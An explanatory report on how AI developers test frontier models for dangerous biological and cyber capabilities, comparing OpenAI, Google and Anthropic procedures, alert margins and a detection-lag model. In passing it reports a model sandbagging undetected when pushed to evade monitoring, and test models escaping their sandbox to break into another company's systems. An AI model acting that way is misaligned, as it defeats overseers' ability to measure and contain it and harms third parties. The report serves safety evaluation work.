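# Staged tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, and when a threshold crossing can be trusted

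## What a capability threshold is and what a test can say about it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build them, and a single model can draft a letter, write software, plan a laboratory experiment and search code for security holes. The term also has a legal sense. AI laws in California and the European Union define the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows those definitions. Safety testers mostly use the looser sense because they care about what a model can do.

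Developers train a model on a very large body of data, rather than programming in each ability, and find out afterwards what it has learned. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that they sometimes fail to find out. Most of what a model learns is useful or harmless, but a dangerous ability often has good uses too. A model that reasons well about biological data can help a vaccine researcher, and OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it could also help people with minimal expertise to recreate a biological threat. Developers therefore test new models for a short list of dangerous capabilities before release.

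OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. To be tracked, an ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Testers must also be able to measure the ability. OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons off the list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

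### A threshold in words

For each area on the list, the developer defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could seriously add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, enough to let them create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what the same person could get from the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it carries out the whole process of making one through connected laboratory equipment, with no human involved. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release for a model rated High, and during development too for one rated Critical.

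This wording may change, since Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. But the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for its November models, still uses the High and Critical levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models were rated High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

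OpenAI's High threshold for biology contains no number, so whether a model has crossed it depends heavily on how testers interpret adjectives such as "basic" and "meaningful". A second-year biology student and a working laboratory technician both have a basic technical background, but tests built around each could give different verdicts. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who write as designers of cybersecurity tests, argue that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, that it should correspond closely to a specific threat, and that experts who look at the same results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI's threshold does well on correspondence to a threat but seems much weaker on agreement, since two reasonable biologists could read the same results and differ over whether the model's help was "meaningful".

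To make a capability threshold something a computer can check, developers set an indicative threshold, a test score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Developers differ in how much they rely on this score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, lists nine developers with capability thresholds and notes that two of them, xAI and Magic, rely on scores from benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) far more than most of the others. It is quick to check whether a model's score passed the indicative threshold, but that doesn't show whether the threshold was set in the right place. That question is easier to argue about before the results come in, which is why Gekker and colleagues want it settled at the design stage.

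### From answers to risk

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work and the model gets 80 right. To conclude anything about bioweapons, the developer has to infer a score from the answers, an ability from the score, and a real-world risk from the ability. Each inference can fail, and for different reasons.

The 100 questions are a sample, and another 100 on the same subject would have given a somewhat different score, as would a second run on the same questions. Refusals are a bigger problem. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a test of dangerous knowledge consists almost entirely of such requests. If the model in the example declined 30 of the questions and answered the other 70 as well as before, it would score 56 instead of 80, even though its knowledge had not changed. To avoid this, testers use a helpful-only model,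 a version with little or no training to refuse. OpenAI's rule is to test a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals.

Outside testers sometimes get such a version too. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio worked with several variants of one checkpoint, a version of a model saved at one point in its training. One variant had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set that customers would encounter. This lets testers measure what the model can do separately from what its safeguards let through. The choice of checkpoint matters because a model still in training may gain abilities after the test.

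A correct score can still overstate or understate a model's ability. It is too high when the model has already seen the answers. Gekker and colleagues consider a test in which the model must find a security flaw in a piece of code. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may reproduce a known solution, and the testers learn nothing about its skill at finding new flaws. If they use a flaw from after training but leave the internet on, the model can look it up. If they turn the internet off, the test no longer resembles a real attack, since real attackers are online. No setting avoids all of these problems, so testers usually need more than one setting.

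OpenAI faced the memory problem with its model Astra in the summer of 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, and the company worried that some of the test had leaked into training. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did far better than the previous model on these, so in this case the suspicion, though reasonable, did not change the conclusion.

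Scores that are too low mostly come from weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through prompting, tools, further training and computing budget. A tester might have a week for this, while a determined attacker might spend months. Techniques also improve after release, so an unchanged model can become more capable in practice. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers set up the situation and pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes a low score weaker evidence of low capability than it would be if testers could reliably catch the behaviour, though it doesn't show that the behaviour happens unprompted.

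Testers don't ask a model to make a real pathogen, so every task is a proxy, a safer stand-in for the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. If another route to the weapon bypasses the tested skill, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

Whether a model's ability creates a risk depends on who uses it and what they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. Everyone starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training, materials or a laboratory, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore make a harm feasible for a well-equipped laboratory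 but still leave a novice far from able to cause it.

The gap between a test and the real task can be wide in biology. CSIS cites two uplift trials, which are experiments that compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. In the first, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The second, a laboratory experiment with 153 participants, found that help from mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multi-step task. The findings are compatible, since writing a protocol is one step and carrying it out takes several more. The gap is narrower in cybersecurity, because both the test and a real attack happen on computers.

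Inferring risk from a model's abilities can also lead testers to underestimate the risk. Testers derive their tasks from a threat model, which is an account of who might do harm and how. If an attacker thinks of a route that the testers did not, there may be no test for it.

### Ruling in, ruling out, and doing neither

Developers can rule a capability in when they have good enough evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, and rule it out when they have good enough evidence that it has not. Often the evidence they have supports neither conclusion.

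Ruling a capability in is easier, in principle, than ruling it out. If the threshold concerns finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, and experts watch the model find several and build working attacks from them, much of the case is made. A few successes may still fall short, since OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "many" hardened systems. Ruling a capability out means defending a claim about everything that anyone might get the model to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version of this claim, called an inability case: the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, as shown by low scores on tests tied to the threshold. The paper also notes that an attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did, so the testers' failure to cause proxy harm does not by itself show that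 attackers would fail to cause real harm.

Failing a proxy task is reassuring only if the skill it tests is necessary for the harm. Passing is alarming only if that skill is close to sufficient. A virology quiz might work reasonably well for ruling out weak models, since someone who knows nothing about the subject will not get far, but very badly for showing that a strong model is dangerous, since causing harm takes much more than knowledge of virology.

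Astra was in the middle region for less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. On 1 September, after more tests and expert assessments, it announced that Astra met the threshold. In August, before that second announcement, the company had already tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a similar decision in July 2025, when OpenAI chose to "treat" a product launch as High in biology and activated the matching safeguards.

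A developer who says "we cannot rule it out" is describing the evidence without saying how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer might think a crossing is 5% likely or 60% likely, and an outsider can't tell which. The statement can also stay true for as long as nobody runs a better test.

### The two errors and what they cost

A false alarm occurs when a test flags a model that has not crossed the threshold, and a miss occurs when it fails to flag one that has. Sensitivity and specificity measure how prone a test is to these errors. Sensitivity is the share of models past the threshold that the test flags, and specificity is the share of the remaining models that it clears. Suppose 10 of 20 models have crossed the threshold. A test that flags 9 of those 10 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also flags 2 of the 10 that have not crossed, its specificity is 80%.

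OpenAI says it aims for "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, which in this example is 9 out of 11, or about 82%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends on how many of the models had crossed the threshold.

The example is artificial because nobody has 20 frontier models whose true status is known, so these rates are mostly informed guesses. A tester can still control the trade-off between them by moving the indicative threshold. Lowering it catches more true crossings but produces more false alarms.

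A false alarm causes needless restriction and delay. Astra shows what this can involve, although OpenAI's final assessment was that it was not a false alarm. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release. It told users that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If the rating had been wrong, most of this would have achieved very little. Gekker and colleagues add that tests that are too strict may, over time, lose people's trust, so that people ignore an alarm when the danger is real.

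When a test misses a dangerous capability, the company releases the model without the safeguards its real abilities call for, and no one has a particular reason to look for trouble. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can still add protections once it discovers the mistake. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies. Damage can also occur before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, an episode that CSIS recounts at some length. This risk is why the Critical level requires safeguards during development, and why a miss at that level is dangerous from the day it happens.

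Given what OpenAI means by severe harm, one miss could easily be worse than many false alarms, which is a reason to make tests cautious. But a developer couldn't use a test that flags every model to identify which ones need protection. Expert studies can sort true alarms from false ones better than automated tests can, but they are too slow and expensive to run on every checkpoint. So a developer has to decide how to combine the two, how much evidence is enough to believe that a model has crossed a threshold, and what to do when a later result contradicts an earlier one.

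## How testing moves from cheap screens to expert studies

Developers combine the two by testing in stages. They screen every candidate model and run a confirming study only on those that the screening tests can't clear. This can save a lot of time. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints to judge in a year, and that screening takes three days, a round of expert-designed tests takes two weeks, and a trial with human participants takes three months. Running every test on all 20 would take 2,140 days. If screening clears 10 checkpoints and the expert-designed tests clear 8 of the other 10, the total is 380 days. (These durations are illustrative, and the three months is a guess.) The drawback is that if the screening tests wrongly clear a dangerous model, experts never test it.

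### Comparison, bottlenecks and simulation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, gives the most general account of the stages in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on common practice. Its examples use early-2025 models, so some of the tests are old, but the order it describes is still recognisable in company procedures.

Testing starts with a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with one the developer has already assessed. Testers give both models the same benchmarks with the same style of prompting. Typical choices are GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and WMDP, which covers knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Testers may begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores look close to a level of concern. The process is almost entirely automated and takes days.

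Testing can end after the initial screening if the new model is weaker than one the developer has already judged safe without special safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that has safeguards and will get the same ones. Even a model that outperforms all earlier models may need no more tests if it is so far from the capability threshold that a large measurement error still wouldn't put it close. Nearer the threshold, a gain of a few points could be a real step towards it. Some developers decide in advance how large an improvement, or how much elapsed time, will trigger deeper testing, however distant the threshold seems. A surprisingly low score can also be a reason to test further, since the set-up may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

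If an older model was wrongly cleared, comparing a new model of the same strength with it will wrongly clear the new one too. Small improvements can also add up, so ten successive models could gain a lot of capability without any of them looking unusual compared with the one before. The remedy is to compare each model with the last one that was fully tested, as Google does and as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. Benchmarks may also miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer. The Frontier Model Forum relies on subject experts to judge whether such an ability changes what an attacker could do.

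If comparison can't clear a model, the developer moves to a bottleneck assessment. Experts name the skills that would-be attackers need to cause serious harm but lack, and testers check whether the model supplies them. For novices trying to make a biological weapon, laboratory skill is an obvious candidate. Testers use specialised benchmarks, red-teaming (in which experts play the attacker) and sometimes controlled trials. They test a helpful-only model where they can, and compare its results with those of human experts. If a novice with the model's help still performs well below an expert on the key technical tasks, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains. For a model near a threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings require more consultation.

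Testing can end if the model lacks one necessary skill. If making a weapon takes five skills and the model supplies four, a novice who lacks the fifth still can't make the weapon. This makes bottleneck assessments an efficient way to clear a model, but only if the experts have picked the right bottleneck. An attacker might also get the fifth skill from another company's model, which testing one model at a time would not reveal, or from a new tool released after the test. If a model supplies all five skills, it has not necessarily crossed the threshold, but the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or go on to the most expensive stage.

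That stage is a threat simulation assessment, in which the developer has people or the model itself attempt a large part of the threat from start to finish. In biology, this usually means an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a core sequence of laboratory steps on a safe stand-in. In cybersecurity, the model may have to find new flaws in test software and build a complete attack from them without human guidance. An uplift trial measures a difference in success rates. To estimate the added risk, analysts can combine this difference with estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed under real conditions, but there is no agreed method for doing so.

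A simulation can clear a model that did well on narrow tests by showing that it is ineffective in a realistic setting or adds little risk. The Frontier Model Forum is cautious about negative results, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect and a slightly different scenario might have revealed one. A trial might also overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. It is hard to know in advance which problem matters more in a given trial.

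The Frontier Model Forum gives no typical duration for simulations but calls them extremely resource-intensive, and doubts that every model needs one. It suggests running them periodically to learn how much risk comes from models of a given strength, then applying the results to similar models. This is a sensible way to save resources, but it has the same weakness as comparison, because the verdict on a new model would depend on a trial of a different one.

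Developers do not always follow this order. The stages often run in parallel or repeat, and an expensive study can be most useful early on. For example, an uplift trial may show that a supposed bottleneck doesn't hold people back, or reveal what score on a cheap test corresponds to success in the laboratory. Some developers also put in safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and continue testing during a limited release. They may never learn whether the model had crossed the threshold.

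### What happens after an alarm

OpenAI has two layers of tests with a committee between them. The automated layer consists of "Scalable Evaluations", each with its own indicative threshold. OpenAI must run them on every frontier model it plans to release and on any AI agent that is a substantial advance on earlier ones, even if only staff will use it. It must also run them on existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because the company is about to publish the weights. An incremental update needs them only if its abilities have jumped unexpectedly. In biology, the tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on laboratory troubleshooting.

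Staff collect the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that might affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, decide that it has not, or ask for a "Deep Dive", OpenAI's version of a confirming study. A Deep Dive may include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies by outside organisations, or anything else the group asks for. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards and release, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI has not published a typical cost or duration for a Deep Dive.

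The group can clear a model without a Deep Dive if its automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. If a score is high, the group may order a Deep Dive, or it may declare a crossing on the automated tests alone. The second option is slightly at odds with OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework, which says that some of the company's tests can help to rule out a crossing but cannot establish one. OpenAI has sometimes dealt with this by treating a model as having crossed the threshold when it was unsure, as it did with ChatGPT agent.

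OpenAI releases models often and wants automated tests that can keep up, so it also plans periodic Deep Dives to check that those tests work. To find dangerous capabilities that the automated tests missed, it would need to run some Deep Dives on models those tests had cleared, because studying only flagged models would reveal false alarms but very few misses. OpenAI's published rules contain no schedule for such checks.

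Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has more steps before an alarm. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and version 3.1 added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less severe. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, but may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.

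Google first gives later versions of the same model a lighter check for material change. After a round of post-training, it looks at the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its danger tests. A new full assessment is necessary only if the version has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. A model can therefore improve a good deal without a full assessment if Google judges that the old argument still stands. This is safer when the old argument was specific, because a new score could disprove "the model cannot plan a multi-step attack on a defended network" much more easily than "the model poses little added risk".

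The full assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test the model against specific threat scenarios. Google sets an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level to warn if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold may be based on expert opinion as well as scores. When a model reaches it, Google examines how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and how much risk it poses, consults internal and external experts as needed, and writes a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of added protections, but if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

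Of the three companies, only Google has written down what happens to an alert threshold after a false alarm. Raising the threshold is reasonable if every new model has begun to trigger it, but a company in a hurry could also raise it whenever it became inconvenient. Google doesn't attach a number to "distant", so an outsider would have trouble telling a justified change from a convenient one. The rules also let Google be more cautious, by testing more often or adjusting its alert thresholds, if models improve so fast that the safety margin looks too thin.

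### Treating doubt as a crossing

The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (May 2025), required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to show that a model was well below each capability threshold. If the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

The low-effort first stage was a preliminary assessment to check only whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if it reached four times the "effective compute" on automated tests in risky subjects, meaning it improved as much as the older model would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computation. A model also met the standard once six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. If neither condition held,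 testing could stop, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment.

A comprehensive assessment came next, and Anthropic aimed to finish it, including the decision, within about a month. It had four parts:

- a convincing case that the company had mapped the main threats and left no substantial one untested
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with checks that a low score reflected the model and not the test design
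- elicitation at the level of a realistic attacker, on a model without its safety training
- an informal forecast of how far scores would rise before the next full assessment

Anthropic, unusually, required the verdict to include a forecast of improvements in elicitation, which made it harder for a model to pass only because it was tested before those improvements arrived. The forecasts were rough, though, and Anthropic described methods for making them as an open research question.

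The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the evidence was good enough to keep the existing safeguards. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment, which tested for the next threshold up. For example, if Anthropic could not show that a model was unable to give serious help with weapons to people with only a basic technical background, the follow-up would test whether the model could give substantial help to state weapons programmes. The policy did not require anyone to resolve the original doubt, and Anthropic expected that models might stay in this uncertain state for a substantial period.

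A company that treats an uncertain result as a threshold crossing accepts more false alarms to avoid missing real crossings. It also loses much of its incentive to run a confirming study. Once the stricter safeguards are in place, an expensive trial can only show that they were unnecessary, and a company that has already paid for them may not care much about that.

Anthropic (2026) replaced this system with version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development. Version 3.4, the fourth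 revision since February, took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the fixed sequence of tests, which is its biggest change for testing. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones did. It must include the results of capability tests, an analysis of each threat, and a statement of whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic no longer tries to specify in advance which tests will determine whether a threshold has been crossed, because it thinks the field is moving too fast for that.

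A dangerous model could be released between two reports, so Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both rules depend on Anthropic noticing the increase in capability or risk. That presumably still requires some form of screening test, but the policy no longer contains a figure like the fourfold one.

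One of the new thresholds, for AI that automates research, would be hard to check with a screening test. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. To judge this, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and a benchmark score can't provide that estimate.

### European rules and OpenAI's unfinished revision

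The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of models that pose "systemic" risks, which broadly means risks of harm on a very large scale. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May partly to meet the Code, so the document gives a good idea of how one company understands this duty. OpenAI commits to testing the specific threats it has identified, running automated tests before release, and considering outside evidence such as external research and serious incidents. When it accepts a risk, it must record why, and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

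Writing down those conditions could matter a great deal when later results contradict a verdict. If a company states in advance that its verdict depends on novices failing at a certain laboratory step, a later trial in which novices succeed automatically reopens the question. Without such a statement, the company can always explain the new result away.

The European and Californian rules also lead OpenAI to count smaller harms than it does under its own Preparedness Framework. A single incident qualifies if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the two upper risk tiers for biology and cybersecurity closely follow the wording of the framework's High and Critical levels. Counting smaller harms does not seem to have lowered the capability threshold, so tests probably won't flag a dangerous model any earlier. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI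 suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which leaves very little first-stage testing for that category.

OpenAI is also still revising its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it promised a version that covers training as well as deployment. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and it was still working on a framework to codify this. A November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards from research through internal use to public release. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 framework, under which it rated Astra Critical.

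The August announcement also describes a staged system that works in minutes instead of weeks. It looks for dangerous behaviour during training and testing rather than dangerous ability, but the design is similar. Detectors that use little compute check every piece of text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Unresolved doubt is therefore a reason to act, as it is under Anthropic's 2025 policy, but OpenAI adds a deadline for resolving it.

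### How much evidence the procedures ask for

The table compares the companies' procedures. The last column covers cases where the first stage points to danger but a later, better study does not.

| Procedure | What triggers testing | First stage | Second stage | Who decides | Can a negative second stage overturn a positive first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A planned release of a frontier model, a major new agent, or a big change in how people can use a model | Scalable Evaluations with indicative thresholds | Deep Dive, if the Safety Advisory Group wants one | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | Yes, by implication: the group weighs all the evidence |
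| Google, April 2026 | First external release of a frontier model, or a later version with a material change | Early warning evaluations with alert thresholds | Closer assessment of the model's distance from the capability threshold | Google, with internal and external experts as needed | Yes, and Google may then change the alert threshold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Routine checks on new and existing models | Preliminary assessment: fourfold effective compute or six months of better elicitation | Comprehensive assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, if it shows the model is well below the threshold; remaining doubt counts as a crossing |
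| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months, plus significantly more capable or riskier models | None fixed | None fixed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and an oversight trust | No rule |

The "yes" in Anthropic's 2025 row is weaker than the other two. A positive preliminary assessment meant only that the model had improved a lot, so a reassuring comprehensive assessment did not really contradict it. At OpenAI and Google, a positive first-stage result is evidence about the dangerous ability itself, so overturning it means judging other evidence to be better. Neither company has published a rule for making that judgment.

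The many numbers in these procedures set when testing starts, how long it should take and how often the company reports. None of the companies commits to a number of confirming tests, or to a probability at which it would consider a crossing established. They describe the strength of the evidence in words instead. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked for "strong evidence" and a "compelling case", and OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment".

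It can be reasonable not to fix the number of confirming tests in advance, because some tests reveal much more than others. Five quizzes on overlapping material may add less than one good laboratory trial, and a company that had to pass "three confirming tests" could choose three easy ones. A fixed number might also delay protections while staff waited for a third result that everyone could predict. But when nobody has set a standard in advance, the people judging the results can set it after seeing them, which is tempting if a crossing would delay a release.

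Companies partly protect against this by dividing the work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers keep the team that tests models separate from the team that builds them, and some also separate the testers from the people who make the final decision. This shields the testers from pressure, but it does less to protect the final decision. At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives who are also responsible for the business make that decision.

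Preregistration, which the Frontier Model Forum says some developers use, addresses the problem more directly. The team records its questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before testing begins, so that nobody can quietly change them later. The Forum adds that this is sometimes a bad idea, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, and a strict plan would hold them to a broken test. A developer could avoid most of this difficulty by allowing changes but recording each one and the reason for it. It could also state beforehand which result from a confirming test would make it withdraw an alarm, since this is easier to decide honestly before anyone knows whether the alarm has gone off.

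## How often to test and how far below the threshold to set the alarm

The interval between full assessments and the score that sets off the alarm are also easier to choose before anyone has seen a result. The two depend on each other, because a developer who tests at intervals will usually find a crossing late. If full assessments come every six months and a dangerous ability is equally likely to emerge at any time in between, the developer will find it three months late on average and nearly six months late at worst. The assessment itself adds weeks to that delay.

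Testing more often shortens the delay but leaves less time for each round. Under its original policy, Anthropic tested every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late because staff were still improving the elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This doubled the average delay, from six weeks to three months on the assumption above. The longer interval may still have been better, since a test run on time with weak elicitation can miss the crossing altogether.

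### Working out the margin

An alert threshold makes up for the delay by sounding the alarm early. A simple rule for setting it is:

alarm level = threshold score − expected growth until the next full assessment − allowance for better elicitation after release − measurement error

Suppose the indicative threshold is a score of 80 out of 100, and a developer's models have been gaining 3 points a month, or 18 points over six months. Allowing another 5 points for elicitation and 5 for measurement error, the alarm should sit 28 points below the threshold, at 52. A model that scores 51 doesn't set off the alarm. At worst, its true score is 56, better elicitation could raise it to 61, and six months of growth would bring its successors to 79, just short of the threshold.

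If growth doubles to 6 points a month and the developer leaves the alarm at 52, that model's successors will cross the threshold after a little over three months, nearly three months before the next full assessment. To keep the six-month interval, the developer would need a margin of 46 points and an alarm at 34. Guessing scores about 25 on a multiple-choice test with four options, so an alarm at 34 would flag almost any model that knew something about the subject. The developer could instead test every three months, which would reduce expected growth between tests to 18 points and allow the alarm to return to 52, but elicitation would be rushed again.

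The growth figure is the least reliable part of the calculation. It usually comes from past models, so it will be too low whenever progress is speeding up. If growth climbs steadily from 3 to 6 points a month over the six months, the total is 27 points instead of 18, and the model that scored 51 could have successors at 88. Progress also comes in jumps, so one release may use up most of the margin. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer big enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this. It couldn't confidently predict the buffer, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

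A wide margin also sets off the alarm too early when growth is slow. At 3 points a month, a model that triggers it with a score of 53 may still be nine months from the threshold, and the developer may respond by running an expensive confirming study.

### A model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out mathematically how late testers are likely to be in detecting dangerous capabilities. They place all danger on a single scale and assume that each test targets some level on it. An AI system fails every test above its true level. Below that level, testers detect what it can do at a higher rate where they have more good tests. Their estimate of the danger is the highest level demonstrated by any test. Because the mathematical model assumes no false alarms, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

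If the detection rate is a constant k, and the system's true level is a distance d past the threshold, the chance that testers have not noticed the crossing is e^(−k × d). If the rate varies along the scale, the sum of each rate times the length of the stretch it covers replaces k × d.

The paper's main illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. With strong testing (a rate of about 2), testers notice the crossing half a step late on average and almost never miss it. With weak testing (about 0.5), they notice it one and a half steps late, and the chance that they still haven't noticed it by level 10 is e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

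Bova and colleagues then suppose that the evaluators lack good tests for anything above level 6, so the rate there drops to 0.1. For the weak testers, the rates now total 0.9 (0.5 for the level just past the threshold and 0.4 for the remaining four levels), and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. The average delay among the crossings they notice falls slightly, from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because they caught most of those early. A developer who judged its tests by how promptly they had caught known crossings might therefore think the tests had improved. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, even the strong testers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

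The paper defines two kinds of failure, bias and lag. Bias means that the estimate of danger falls below the true level. With steady testing, the gap settles at about 1/k, which is half a level for strong testers and two levels for weak ones, but it grows quickly once systems pass the tests' range. Lag is the delay in noticing that a system has crossed the threshold. Fixing the lag does not necessarily fix the bias. If evaluators put all their good tests well above the threshold, they will probably notice the crossing eventually, but they will have seen little of the approach and may be unprepared.

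The same formula gives the value of an alert threshold. Suppose the alarm is set two levels below the real threshold. The strong testers have a 98% chance of triggering it before the model crosses the real threshold, and the weak testers have a 63% chance. To reach 98%, the weak testers would have to set their alarm eight levels below the real threshold, which is only at level 5. A margin can make up for infrequent testing, but it compensates poorly for weak tests.

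The simulations also cover how evaluators build up their tests over time. When competition between companies reduces spending on new tests, the early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and then the bias grows suddenly. In the paper's example, this happens just past the threshold. The pattern is particularly harmful because the good early record gives people a reason to trust the tests. Spending only on tests near the current frontier lets small errors accumulate, while spending only on tests near a distant threshold hides the trend towards it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two, and warn that the longer evaluators wait, the more they must spend in less time.

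All of these numbers are illustrative. The paper concedes that it is hard to infer detection rates from real tests, so the model is better for comparing ways of testing than for calculating a margin. Several of its assumptions also look worse after 2026:

- A single scale of danger doesn't fit Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology.
- False alarms do happen. Because the estimate is the highest level that any test has shown, one test with leaked answers could push it up and keep it there.
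- Detection rates may fall as models improve, especially if they can underperform on purpose, as Astra could when testers pushed it to.
- Growth has not been steady. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Over a six-month interval, that is a 3.2-fold increase instead of a 1.7-fold one.

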